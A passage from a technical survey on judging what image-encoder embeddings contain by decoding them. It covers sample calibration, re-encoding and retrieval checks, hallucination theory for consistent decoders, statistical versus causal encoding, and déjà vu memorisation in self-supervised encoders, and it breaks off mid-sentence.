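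Pixels don't correspond to attributes, so if a white swan appears in a different place in each sample, the pixel variance is high although the species never changes. A clear sky gives a low variance whether or not the embedding affects it. Contrast also affects the variance, since a white head changes the pixels much more when it moves across dark water than across pale mist. *ARCO* (2026) notes that a decoder trained on noisy images may also reproduce the camera's noise, and its samples will then differ even where they show the same scene.

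Pixel variance has a mixed record as a measure of likely error. In *Generative Diffusion Priors for 3D Mapping of the Dark Universe* (2026), the spread of the samples rose almost in proportion to the true error, with a correlation of 0.92. The researchers first averaged the errors of points with similar spread, so this correlation doesn't describe individual points. *BEACON* (2026) drew 16 samples for each microscope image in four datasets. On two sets of organoid images, the spread understated the error by more as the spread grew. On the other two datasets, it overstated the error where the spread was greatest. A single correction factor did not fix these mismatches.

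### Checking the decoder against held-out originals

Researchers can test whether a decoder's samples vary by the right amount if they have originals that it did not train on. If the samples follow p(x|z), the original is one more draw from the same distribution. So among held-out originals for which 90% of the samples show water, about 90% of those originals should show water. A decoder that has collapsed onto one head direction for each embedding fails this test, because its samples all show that direction but match the original's only half of the time.

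For a quantity such as the brightness of the background, researchers can rank each original among its samples. With nine samples there are ten possible ranks, and each should occur about 10% of the time. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) explains that a U-shaped histogram of ranks means the samples vary too little, because the originals fall at the extremes too often, while a hump in the middle means the samples vary too much. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) instead divides the difference between the original value and the sample average by the samples' standard deviation. Over many images, an average of this ratio other than 0 indicates bias, and a spread above 1 indicates that the samples vary too little.

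Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, tested whole images. They blurred small photographs, added noise, and restored each one 100 times with a diffusion method called DDRM. They then drew a boundary around the average restoration, wide enough to contain 95% of the samples. The original photograph fell inside it in 0.0% of 2,500 trials. Yet DDRM's restorations were by far the most accurate of the five methods they tested, so a method can restore images accurately and still produce samples that vary too little.

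The test by Thong and colleagues is very strict because the distance adds up over 27,648 colour values. A small error in most pixels can put the original outside the boundary even if attributes such as water appear with the right frequency. Still, narrow samples are a common problem. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) used simple signals for which the researchers could calculate the correct distribution, and regions meant to contain the original 90% of the time generally contained it much less often. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) found that every method it tested was overconfident on at least one problem. But in *OneFlowSBI* (2026), a whole-image test on 1,000 pairs found only mild overconfidence.

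Samples can also be overconfident about what is missing. *The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026) reconstructed astronomical images and found that the samples were about right on features strong enough to detect, but too confident that weaker features were absent. An embedding decoder could likewise omit a small object from every sample, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the embedding rules it out.

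A decoder can pass a calibration test without using the embedding. If 70% of the originals have water, a decoder that ignores the embedding passes by drawing water 70% of the time for every image. The decoder that uses the embedding half of the time fails, because it draws a swan in only 75% of the samples for embeddings that encode "swan", when all of those originals are swans. Researchers therefore also need to compare the samples with a baseline drawn without the embedding. If calibrated samples match the baseline, either the embedding doesn't encode the attribute or the decoder ignores it.

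Calibration is also averaged over images, so a method could pass while being too narrow for some images and too broad for others, as Thong and colleagues point out. Grouping the images by embedding or category can reveal this, but grouping them by the attribute itself would make even an ideal decoder look miscalibrated. For a swan without water, only 10% of such a decoder's samples match the original. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) makes the same point about scientific measurements, where even an exact method may not reach its stated success rate for one fixed true value.

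### When there is no original

Some embeddings have no original image, for example because a researcher edited them or averaged several to make them, or because a world model predicted them. Comparing the samples with a baseline still shows whether the decoder's output depends on the embedding, but there is no original to check the variety of the samples against. The Hallucination Index, which *ARCO* describes, has a similar limitation because it compares reconstructions with a reference distribution known to be free of hallucinations.

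For a world model, the frame that the camera later recorded can only partly show whether the decoded samples reflect the predicted embedding. If the samples show the cup on the left and the recorded frame shows it on the right, the world model may have predicted the wrong position, or it may not have specified a position and the decoder may have filled one in too confidently. Researchers can first calibrate the decoder on embeddings of real frames, but the result applies to predicted embeddings only as far as they resemble those of real frames.

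## What re-encoding and retrieval checks can and cannot show

Even when no original image exists, researchers can check a decoded picture by passing the picture through the frozen encoder and comparing the result with z, the embedding the decoder received. This check, called re-encoding, needs no labels and exposes some errors. For example, if the decoder receives the embedding of a swan and draws a duck, the encoder returns the embedding of a duck, which doesn't match z.

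The simplest score is the distance or similarity between the original embedding and the embedding of the decoded image. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), for example, gives a generator a CLIP embedding, re-encodes the resulting image with CLIP, and averages the cosine similarity over 1,024 samples. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Whether an average of 0.6 is good depends on how similar the embeddings of unrelated images are, so the score needs to be compared with that baseline.

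### Ranking the original among 50,000 photographs

Bordes and colleagues decoded embeddings of photographs from the ImageNet validation set and re-encoded the resulting pictures. For each picture, they ranked the set's 50,000 photographs by how close their embeddings were to the picture's. The original photograph has rank 1 if its embedding is the closest. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank, so it is 1 for first place and 1/2 for second.

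| Encoder | Mean rank of the original | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised | 5.65 | 0.69 |

For the four self-supervised encoders, the original nearly always came first. For the supervised encoder, it came first for between 38% and 69% of the pictures. The upper limit holds because each first place counts as 1 in the average, and the lower limit holds because every other place counts as at most 0.5.

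Bordes and colleagues attribute the lower score to the encoder. Training on labels gives photographs of the same class similar embeddings, so a small error in the decoded picture is enough to rank a different photograph first. The "swan" encoder is an extreme case. If half of the 50,000 pictures showed swans, all 25,000 would have the same embedding. With ties broken at random, the original's average rank would be about 12,500, even with an ideal decoder.

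The decoder was probably also at fault. In Shirahama and colleagues' test on a supervised ResNet-50, pictures from the same kind of decoder were typically further from the target than the nearest real photograph was. Crowded embeddings can't explain that. The decoder did better with DINO. In the examples Bordes and colleagues show, its samples were closer to the original than any photograph in the ImageNet training set, and closer than altered copies of the original, such as cropped or recoloured ones.

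### What a pass means

A realistic picture passes the re-encoding check if its embedding is within the tolerance of z. By definition, a pass shows only that the picture belongs to the feasible set. Any picture of a swan passes for the embedding "swan", whether the bird is on water or grass and whichever way its head faces, so a pass can't show that the background or the direction of the head came from the embedding.

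Failures are more informative. The poorly trained decoder that used its embedding only half the time would draw a duck in 25% of its "swan" samples, and re-encoding would catch every duck. But re-encoding would never catch a decoder that always draws the swan facing left, because each of those pictures is feasible.

A rank of 1 sounds more demanding than a pass within a tolerance, but picking one item out of 50,000 takes only

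log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

of information. Sixteen yes-or-no answers are enough to give every photograph in the set a different label. If the answers were as random as coin tosses, some photographs would share a label, but 23 answers would still single out the original more than 99% of the time. A decoder could therefore get a couple of dozen broad attributes right, invent everything else and still score close to 1. The pictures may contain far more information about the original than this, but a test with 50,000 candidates can't demonstrate it.

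Comparing predicted classes is an even weaker check. In the label test by Neukirch and colleagues, ResNet-50's top label matched the original's for 63% of the pictures decoded from its full grid. They also generated pictures from class names alone, with no embedding, and the classifier's top label was the right class for 68% of them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one uses the classifier's own label for the original and the other uses the true class. But a picture generated from the word "zebra" can do as well on this test as one decoded from a photograph of a zebra, so a matching label is no evidence that the decoded picture shows the zebra's pose or surroundings correctly.

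### Pictures that match the embedding but show nothing

The feasible set contains only realistic images, but re-encoding can't check whether an image is realistic. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, started with a white canvas and a target embedding. Their program randomly changed one colour value of one pixel, kept the change if it brought the canvas's embedding closer to the target, and repeated this 50,000 times. The finished images looked almost blank, with fewer than 1% of their colour values changed on average.

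For the encoder DINOv3, each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs from one class. In 85.8% of cases, the near-blank image was closer to its own target than to any of the other 999. Its median similarity to the target was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for real photographs of the class. Changing the same number of values at random had almost no effect, so the search must have found patterns the encoder responds to strongly.

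Other methods lead to similar results. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adjusted images until they produced the same response as a reference image in a late layer of a network, and people often couldn't recognise what the images showed. Even a generator trained on photographs can produce unrecognisable pictures. When Shirahama and colleagues steered one towards CLIP embeddings, every picture came closer to its target than the nearest real photograph did. Three graduate students rated the pictures and still chose the lowest rating, "unrecognisable", in 6% of cases for one set of photographs and 14% for another.

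All of these methods search for an image that matches the embedding, so a good match shows only that the search worked. This is less of a problem for a decoder like that of Bordes and colleagues, which doesn't use the encoder while generating an image. Checking with a second encoder also helps, because the near-blank images of Gupta and colleagues work only on the model they were made for. Neukirch and colleagues checked their pictures with three classifiers. For pictures decoded from ResNet-50 features, the expected class was among ResNet-50's own top five labels in 87% of cases, and among the other two classifiers' top five in 85% and 87%. The pictures therefore contained objects that other networks could recognise. But this check can't show whether a detail came from the first encoder's embedding, since the second encoder will recognise a kettle even if the decoder invented it.

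### Failures that are not the decoder's fault

A re-encoding test should compare the same numbers that the decoder received. Neukirch and colleagues compared embeddings position by position across the grid, even for decoders that had received only the grid's average. Those decoders scored between 0.09 and 0.18, while decoders that had received the full grid scored between 0.40 and 0.61. Even an ideal decoder given only the average could score badly on this comparison, because it could draw a zebra on the other side of the picture and the average might not change. The fair test would have been to average the re-encoded grid too and compare the two averages.

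A re-encoding check can also fail because no image has the embedding being decoded. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the internal features of image networks, then searched for the image that best fitted the noisy features. In the lower and middle layers of one network, they recovered the original image almost perfectly even when the noisy features had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original ones. Re-encoding such an image would give features close to the original ones and far from the noisy ones, so the check would fail even though the image was correct.

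This can also happen with an embedding that a world model predicted or a researcher edited. As with calibration, running the test first on embeddings of real frames shows how much error to expect from the decoder alone.

### Why a consistent decoder can still hallucinate

A pass places one picture in the feasible set but doesn't show how varied the rest of the set is. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* gives a theory of how this variety limits any decoder. The researchers developed it for devices such as scanners, whose measurement of an image x is

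y = f(x) + e

where f is a known process and e is noise of size less than ε. The process f doesn't have to be linear, so it can be an encoder. They call a decoder consistent if f(x̂) is within ε of y for every picture x̂ that it produces. A consistent decoder is therefore one that always passes re-encoding.

Their definition of a hallucination is narrower than the one used so far. It requires that all of a decoder's samples cluster around a realistic picture x′ with a false detail, and that they are not all equally close to the true image x. A decoder that draws swans facing both ways doesn't hallucinate in this sense, although the direction in any one sample is still hallucinated in the wider sense.

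Proposition 3.1 limits which details a consistent decoder can hallucinate. The true image satisfies ‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ ε because the noise is no larger than that. The false picture satisfies ‖f(x′) − y‖ ≤ ε because the decoder produced it and the decoder is consistent. It follows that

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x′) − y‖ + ‖y − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε.

A consistent decoder can only hallucinate details that change the embedding by at most 2ε, where ε is the noise level. If replacing a swan with a duck changes the embedding by more than that, the decoder can't hallucinate the duck.

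The size of a hallucination depends on the diameter D of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two images in it. A consistent decoder that produces only realistic pictures can't be wrong by more than D, because the true image and the decoded one are both in the set. If the decoder's samples all lie within a distance η of one another, and η is less than D/2, the decoder must hallucinate for at least one image in the set (Theorem 3.6).

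To see why, take two feasible images x₁ and x₂ at distance D. No picture can be closer than D/2 to both, since its distances to them must add up to at least D. Any sample is therefore at least D/2 from one of them, say x₂, and the other samples are all within η of that sample. If x₂ was the true image, the samples cluster around a wrong picture.

In the running example, suppose the distance between two pictures is 0 if the swans' heads face the same way and 1 if they face opposite ways. Then D = 1. A decoder that always draws the swan facing left has a spread of 0, so it must be wrong for right-facing swans, although it passes the re-encoding check every time. An ideal generative decoder has a spread of 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An ideal regression decoder draws a swan with two faint heads, which is equally far from both possibilities. The theorem doesn't apply to this decoder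 either, because its picture isn't realistic.

The theorem also covers decoders whose output hardly changes when the measurement changes by less than the noise level. So adding noise during training, which some researchers do to make decoders more robust, doesn't prevent hallucinations.

### Searching a dataset for the feasible set

Nobody can list all realistic images, so the researchers estimate the diameter from a dataset. Their algorithm computes f for every image in it. For a given measurement y, it keeps the images for which f is within ε of y and finds the two that differ most. The distance between these two can't exceed the true diameter and approaches it as the dataset grows. Any decoder's worst-case error is at least half this distance. A person can also compare the two images to see what the measurement doesn't determine. If the search finds no images, the method gives no answer.

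The researchers tried this on a diffusion decoder that sharpens satellite images fourfold. The dataset held only 179 large images, too few for any two to have nearly the same low-resolution copy. So they cut the images into more than 160,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with a low-resolution copy of 4 by 4. Many of these small copies nearly coincided, and the search could return two quite different patches for the same input. The decoder's worst-case error, measured against the two patches that differed most, was often close to half the distance between them, which is the minimum possible. The researchers take this to mean that the decoder produced something near the middle rather than a sharp guess. But each patch excludes its surroundings, which would make some of the alternatives unlikely, such as a field in the middle of a forest.

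The search found no suitable pairs among more than 16,500 brain scan slices, because even the pairs with the most similar measurements were different enough for a decoder to tell them apart. So the researchers made pairs by replacing the fluid-filled space in the centre of one brain with that of another. On the 1,686 pairs they kept, the decoder's worst-case error was rarely as low as the minimum but was of the same order of magnitude.

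For embeddings, *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a similar search. The researchers looked for pairs of real images with similar CLIP embeddings but different embeddings from a second encoder, DINOv2. They inspected each pair and wrote questions about the visible differences. They then tested language models that accept images, many of which use CLIP to process them. All the models did poorly on these questions. This suggests that CLIP embeddings capture the differences only weakly, although a language model could also fail to use information it receives. The search can't find differences that DINOv2 also misses.

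### What the theory needs before it applies to embeddings

An encoder adds no noise, so somebody has to choose ε, and the results depend heavily on that choice. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* shows this with decoders trained to restore handwritten digits that had been blurred and shrunk. No two digits in the dataset had exactly the same small copy, so with ε = 0 the estimated diameter was zero. A decoder trained without noise made no hallucinations on 100 test images, even for the digits 1, 3 and 4, which it had never seen in training. But the closest small copies were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, and decoders trained with noise of 0.3 and 0.6 did hallucinate, with one of them turning a 4 into a 9.

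Two photographs almost never have exactly the same embedding, so with ε = 0 the feasible set would usually contain only the original, and nothing could count as hallucinated. A more useful ε is the decoder's precision, which researchers can estimate from the re-encoding distances of its samples. In the ResNet-50 test by Shirahama and colleagues, a tolerance that large would usually admit at least one other real photograph. If the embedding comes from a world model, the model's typical prediction error is another reasonable choice.

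The theory also requires a distance between images that reflects the attribute in question. Pixel error over a whole image barely changes when a small detail does, so the researchers measured it only inside a chosen region. The theorem also assumes that every decoded picture is realistic, which they note is hard to guarantee. Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the decoder is wrong for some image in the feasible set, not whether the picture on the screen is wrong.

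### Retrieval as decoding without invention

A program can search a gallery of real images for those whose embeddings are closest to z, instead of generating an image from z. These nearest neighbours contain no invented details because they are real images. Bordes and colleagues observed that an embedding's neighbours often share attributes such as the background. These shared attributes therefore provide a second source of evidence about what z encodes, one that doesn't depend on how well a decoder was trained.

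Comparing decoded samples with nearest neighbours can expose a faulty decoder. Suppose every sample decoded from "swan" faces left, but about half of the nearest neighbours face right. Then the embedding doesn't fix the direction, and the decoder's samples vary too little. Ten neighbours would be enough to show this, because if each were equally likely to face either way, all ten would face the same way only once in 512 cases.

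Neighbours have the same correlations as the images they are drawn from. Among the neighbours of "swan", 90% show water and 95% show a clear sky, the same rates as in samples from an ideal decoder. The neighbours therefore need a baseline too, and a random selection from the gallery provides one with almost no extra work.

The more serious limit is what the gallery contains. In the CLIP experiment by Shirahama and colleagues, the nearest photographs were at an average squared distance of 1.2 to 1.3 from the target, while decoded pictures came within 0.06 to 0.09. The photographs were too far from the target for differences among them to show that the embedding leaves an attribute undetermined. The gallery may have no image with the right combination of attributes.

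Enlarging the gallery only slowly increases the number of attributes that a retrieved image can be expected to match. If an embedding fixes k independent yes-or-no attributes, each true of half of all images, a random image matches them all with probability 1/2ᵏ. On average, a gallery of 50,000 images contains one full match when k is about 15.6, and a gallery of 1.28 million contains one when k is about 20.3, so a gallery about 25 times larger adds fewer than five attributes.

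Bordes and colleagues, for example, edited the embedding of a clothed dog. The decoder could draw the clothes from the embedding, but the gallery had too few clothed dogs, so a viewer who looked only at what most of the neighbours shared would have missed the clothes.

Researchers also use retrieval to look for training images that a decoder has copied. Bordes and colleagues looked up the training images closest to several of their samples and judged that the samples were new.

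### Editing one detail

To test one detail, a researcher can change only that detail in the decoded picture and run the edited picture through the encoder. If the edited picture still looks realistic and its embedding is within the tolerance of z, both versions are feasible and the embedding doesn't determine the detail. If the embedding moves outside the tolerance, the encoder responds to something in the edit.

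This test works well on the swan picture. Turning the head leaves the embedding at "swan", so the decoder invented the head's direction. Replacing the water with grass also leaves it at "swan", so the embedding doesn't determine the water, although it makes water more likely. Repeated samples and nearest neighbours could easily have suggested that the embedding does determine the water. Replacing the swan with a duck changes the embedding.

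For linear measurements there is a shortcut, which *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* used on the pictures of buildings and houses and on brain scans. It removes the part of a detail that would affect the measurement and pastes the rest into the image. A cyst added to a brain scan this way still looked like a cyst, but the picture decoded from the new measurement showed no sign of it, so a patient could have such a cyst without the decoded scan showing it. The shortcut failed for a larger mass, as it did for the houses, because both left too clear a trace in the measurement.

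This shortcut doesn't work for image encoders, because they are linear only for minute changes. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measured how much an image can change before a linear approximation of the encoder breaks down. For three supervised encoders, the median limit was between 0.07 and 0.20 grey levels when the approximation could be off by at most 10%, and it stayed below one grey level even when the allowed error was 50%. An ordinary colour channel has 256 levels, so any visible edit is far beyond the limit. The researcher therefore has to re-encode the edited picture, which takes only one more pass through the encoder.

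The tolerance needs a baseline here too, since editing software may alter more than the detail. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) shows pairs of images that look identical but have very different embeddings. The researchers made these pairs by deliberate search, so an ordinary edit is unlikely to shift the embedding that far by accident, but it could cause a smaller shift. A sensible control is to have the software redraw the same region without changing what it shows, then measure how far the embedding moves.

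*Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) shows why such a control is needed. It uses shifts in DINO features to find the edited part of a picture, and compares the results with those for the authentic picture, where the features also drift. The encoder that located edits most accurately did not have the largest difference between edited and authentic pictures, so part of its apparent success must have come from drift unrelated to the edit.

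Even when an edit moves the embedding outside the tolerance, the embedding may not require the original detail, because the edit tests only one alternative. Removing a kettle from a decoded kitchen might push the embedding outside the tolerance, while replacing it with a toaster might not. The researcher should therefore try several replacements before concluding that the embedding requires a kettle. A single realistic replacement that stays within the tolerance shows that the embedding doesn't require one.

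## Details that are seen, inferred or remembered

The tests described so far give conflicting answers about the water behind the swan. Water appears in 90% of samples drawn with the embedding "swan" and 70% of samples drawn without the embedding, so by the definition used so far, the embedding encodes the water. But replacing the water with grass leaves the embedding at "swan", so the encoder doesn't respond to the water. The increase from 70% to 90% comes entirely from the species, because swans are usually on water.

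Both results are correct, and they seem to conflict because "encoded" has two meanings. In the statistical sense, an embedding z encodes an attribute if knowing z changes the attribute's probability. In the causal sense, z encodes an attribute only if changing that attribute alone in the input changes z. The "swan" embedding encodes the species in both senses, the water only in the statistical sense, and the clear sky in neither.

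Conversely, an embedding can encode a detail on the causal reading but not on the statistical one. Imagine an encoder that records only whether the bird's head points towards the light, in a set of pictures where the light is equally likely to come from either side. Turning the head always changes z. But given z alone, each direction of the head still has a 50% probability, because a viewer would also need to know where the light is.

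### What could be learned from the embedding

The statistical reading suits questions about what someone could learn from z. Suppose a company stores the embeddings of its customers' photographs and an intruder copies them. If the intruder guesses that there is water behind a swan, the guess will be right 90% of the time, and the customer loses the same amount of privacy whether the encoder responded to the water or only to the bird.

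A trained decoder also fits the statistical reading, because it draws water behind swans as often as water appears there in its training images, whatever the reason swans and water appear together.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". The statistical reading matches the least restrictive of their three levels, on which an internal state represents anything it carries information about, much as a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They note that this usage is common in machine learning, where it lets people study a representation's properties without arguing over whether it really is one.

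The drawback is that a state then represents many things at once. Their example is a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, and nothing singles out one of these as what it really represents. Similarly, "swan" represents the bird, the water and anything else that is more common around swans.

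Baker and colleagues also point out that this level cannot account for misrepresentation. A person who puts on glasses that flip the view will reach the wrong way for a cup, but their visual system carries as much information as before. A decoded image would hide this kind of error. If an encoder consistently swapped left and right, the decoder would learn from its training pairs to swap them back.

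Onoo and colleagues give an information-based definition that does allow for errors. They choose a readout procedure and say that an embedding represents whatever the procedure recovers from it, regardless of what caused the embedding. This covers dreams and illusions, where brain activity has content that doesn't match any stimulus. The embedding misrepresents the input if the readout differs from the truth, as long as the encoder and readout together can correctly tell at least some inputs apart.

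Suppose the readout outputs "water" for "swan" and "no water" for "duck", which is correct for 90% of the swans. If a swan is on grass and its decoded picture shows a lake, the encoder got the species right and the readout wrongly inferred the background. Saying that the embedding misrepresents the background is convenient, but it assigns the readout's error to the embedding. It also implies that changing the readout would change what the same embedding represents.

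### What the encoder registered in this picture

The causal reading suits questions about one input. If a decoded frame shows a cup on a shelf, a robot's operator may want to know whether the frame would have changed had the cup been on the floor. The statistical reading can't answer this, because the decoder may draw the cup on the shelf only because cups are usually there.

A causal result also carries over to other sets of pictures. In pictures from a park where most of the swans sit on the grass and most of the ducks swim, "swan" would make water less likely, so the statistical relationship would reverse even though the encoder hadn't changed. Replacing the water in a picture with grass would still leave z at "swan".

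It is difficult to change one attribute alone. Turning a swan into a duck, for example, also changes the length of its neck. An edit can also produce a picture so unusual that the encoder's response to it means little. The result also depends on the tolerance chosen for z.

The two readings differ less when attributes vary independently. If someone pasted birds onto backgrounds at random, the species would carry no information about the water, so any remaining link between z and the water would have to come from the encoder responding to the water. How the images were collected therefore matters as much as how well an attribute can be predicted from z. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) similarly finds that knowing whether a model predicts brain states or makes predictions from them isn't enough to interpret it causally, so it gives separate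 rules for stimulus-based and response-based experiments.

Neither reading requires anything to use the attribute afterwards. An encoder may respond to the water while no later stage of the system uses that information. Baker and colleagues treat use as a separate level, which concerns how an internal state affects what the system does next.

### A black swan from a patch of water

Details in an embedding can also come from the encoder's training images. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) took a photograph from a self-supervised encoder's training set and gave the encoder a crop that showed only water. From the crop's embedding, they recovered a black swan that was in the photograph but outside the crop.

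Their test used two encoders, a target model trained on one set of ImageNet photographs, A, and a reference model trained in the same way on another set, B. In some runs the two training sets shared extra photographs, but every test photograph belonged to only one of them. The test photographs had boxes marking their main objects. The team cropped each one to the largest rectangle that didn't touch any box, so that only background remained.

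They then tried to infer the missing object from the crop's embedding. They found the crop's 100 nearest neighbours in a third set of 500,000 labelled photographs and took a majority vote among their labels, once using the target model's embeddings and once using the reference model's.

This might work because training rewards these encoders for giving different crops of a photograph similar embeddings. After enough training on the same photograph, an encoder may give a particular patch of water nearly the same embedding as the black swan beside it, and the patch's nearest neighbours will then be pictures of black swans.

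The reference model shows how much correlation alone can achieve. It has never received the photograph, so apart from luck it can only infer the object from something visible in the crop. For example, a basketball player in the crop makes a basketball likely.

With the VICReg encoder, the reference model did far better than the 1 in 1,000 expected by chance, but the target model did better still. On the 1% of crops whose neighbours agreed most strongly, the target model was right almost 95% of the time. For more than 15% of all the test photographs, the target model found the right label and the reference model did not. The reverse was true for less than 5%.

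Meehan and colleagues treat the second figure as luck and subtract it, concluding that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set. The subtraction gives the same result as comparing the two models' accuracies. If M is the share that only the target model gets right, R the share that only the reference model gets right, and C the share that both get right, then

target accuracy − reference accuracy = (M + C) − (R + C) = M − R.

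The test gives only a lower bound on memorisation, because C can include photographs that the target model has memorised too. Suppose the target model had memorised every picture in the swan and duck set. From the background alone, the best guess is a swan if there is water and a duck if there isn't, which is right for 45% + 25% = 70% of the pictures. The target model would be right every time, so the test would give 30%, even though the model had memorised all the pictures.

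The picture of the black swan is weaker evidence than the label test. The team averaged the embeddings of the crop's five nearest neighbours and decoded that average, not the crop's own embedding, with a decoder of the type that Bordes and colleagues had developed. The team used the crop's embedding to select the neighbours, but the details of the swan came from other photographs and from the decoder. When they did the same with a photograph that the encoder hadn't trained on, they could tell only that the object was probably some kind of waterbird.

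Other examples show the difference between inferring an object and remembering it. One crop from a photograph of a dam included part of a concrete structure, and both models found dams among its neighbours. Another crop showed only water, and the reference model placed it near sea turtles and submarines, while the target model's neighbours were all dams. For some photographs of badgers, the target model's neighbours belonged to the right species, European or American, although ImageNet gives both the same label. The team picked the badgers by hand from the most confident cases, so they don't indicate how often this happens.

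### How a detail can be in the embedding but not in the input

The encoder received a crop showing only water, but it had trained on the whole photograph, so information about the black swan reached the embedding through the encoder's weights. This is consistent with the rule that processing can't add information. If the photograph had played no part in the training, the embedding couldn't carry more information about the swan than the crop does.

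Samples decoded from embeddings of training photographs can therefore make an encoder seem to capture more than it does. Researchers should use photographs that neither the encoder nor the decoder was trained on, unless they are studying memorization.

They should also check which layer they are decoding. The figures above are for the projector's output, which users normally discard. In VICReg's backbone, the effect was close to zero. In SimCLR, which has a smaller projector, the effect was about as strong in the backbone as in the projector, and Meehan and colleagues could still identify dams from crops that showed only water.

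### How large the effect is

The amount of memorisation varies widely with the training method. Meehan and colleagues define the déjà vu score as the gap between the two models' accuracies, usually on the 20% of crops where each model is most confident. The score was 8.0 points for BYOL and 8.9 for a network trained on labels, but more than 30 for VICReg and Barlow Twins. VICReg's score rose from under 10 after 250 passes through the training data to over 30 after 1,000. The gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training images and on new ones, a common check for overfitting, changed by only a few points over the same period.

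Later work finds less memorisation in publicly released models. Training a reference encoder on separate data is impractical for large released models, so Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) used simpler references in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*. One was a classifier trained to predict the object from background crops, and another estimated the object from a list of things detected in the crop. For VICReg and Barlow Twins, the classifier gave average scores similar to the original test's. DINO scored much lower by either method.

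The released versions of these encoders, which were trained on all of ImageNet, scored lower than versions trained on 300,000 photographs. The researchers suspect that more training data reduces memorisation. However, Meehan and colleagues saw almost no change between 100,000 and 500,000 photographs, so other differences in training may explain the lower scores.

Classifications of individual photographs are much less reliable than these averages. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that different references gave the same result for only about 40% of samples, so a photograph can count as remembered with one reference and as inferred with another.

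The effect also occurs in models that link images with text. In *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) use the embedding of a training image's caption to retrieve other images. These contain more of the objects in the original image than the caption or ordinary correlations would explain. The effect was small in the CLIP models that Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested. For the ten most likely objects, the gap between target and reference was about 0.06 or 0.07, on measures where 0 means no memorisation.

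Some researchers doubt that the déjà vu score measures only memory. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared it with another memorisation score, and the two diverged on masked autoencoders, which learn with most of each image hidden. These models had much higher déjà vu scores than other encoders. According to the paper, this is because learning from fragments creates strong links between pieces of background and objects, and the déjà vu test uses those links.

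*Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that the version for images and text checks only which objects are present, so it misses remembered spatial relationships and visual patterns. This version also needs a public dataset similar to the training data, which may not exist.

### Making the edited pictures

Testing the causal interpretation requires many pictures that differ in one attribute, and painting them by hand is slow. Bender and colleagues instead generate them with a diffusion decoder attached to a frozen encoder. They call these pictures counterfactuals because each shows how a real photograph might have looked with one thing changed.

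They first need a dictionary, a set of directions in the embedding space that ideally correspond to one concept each. The directions can come from labelled attributes or from methods that look for structure in the embeddings without labels. If v is a direction and c is the photograph's position along it, the edit moves the embedding to

z′ = z + (c′ − c) v

where c′ is the highest or lowest position found among a set of real images. This limit keeps that position realistic, though the edited embedding as a whole could still be unlike that of any real image.

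Decoding z′ from fresh noise would give a different scene. The program therefore finds the noise that makes the decoder reproduce the original photograph from z, and reuses it with z′. The noise supplies what the embedding leaves open, such as pose and layout, so most of the photograph should stay the same. Bender and colleagues say they observe this split between noise and embedding in practice but can't guarantee it.

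The method edits the embedding, while the causal reading concerns edits to the input. In the running example, suppose an ideal decoder changes "swan" to "duck" for 100 swan pictures, and the recovered noise behaves like fresh noise. Water appears in 90 of the originals but should appear in only about 50 of the edited pictures, so at least 40 or so must lose their water. Someone comparing the pairs might conclude that the embedding contains the background, but editing the embedding also changes whatever correlates with the edited attribute, so it can't separate seen details from inferred ones.

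A better approach is to make the pictures with one encoder and test them on another. An editor built on a more detailed encoder could replace the water with grass and keep the swan, and the researcher could then pass both pictures through the species encoder. Similarly, Bender and colleagues edit photographs using CLIP embeddings and test the results on classifiers that use features from a different encoder, DINOv3.

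In one experiment, a classifier was trained to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using photographs chosen so that a jet of water gave the answer away. Moving the embedding along the water-jet direction should have changed the classifier's decision in 444 cases. The decoded picture changed it in 109, and in 92 of those, re-encoding the picture confirmed a move in the intended direction. For a direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire", the decision should have changed in 309 cases, but only 4 passed both checks. An edit that looks important in the embedding can thus have almost no effect once it is decoded into a picture.

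They also found a shortcut they had not planted. A classifier for freight and passenger cars relied partly on receding railway tracks, and would classify an empty track as a freight car. After they retrained it on pictures edited along the direction for tracks, its average accuracy across groups of photographs with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

The edits are often too broad for a strict causal test. Bender and colleagues report that many of their edits to ImageNet photographs are not minimal, and that the edits for tracks often rearrange the whole scene. The re-encoding check confirms only that the intended position moved the right way, and other attributes could have moved with it. Some directions don't match any recognisable concept. Before using an edited picture to test an encoder, a researcher needs to look at it and discard it if more than one thing has changed.

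### A procedure for separating the three

Suppose samples drawn with an embedding show water more often than the baseline does. A researcher can find out why by combining three tests.

The first is to hold the correlated attribute fixed. The researcher takes new photographs of swans, some on water and some on grass, and decodes the embedding of each. With the species encoder, both groups give water in 90% of the samples, because

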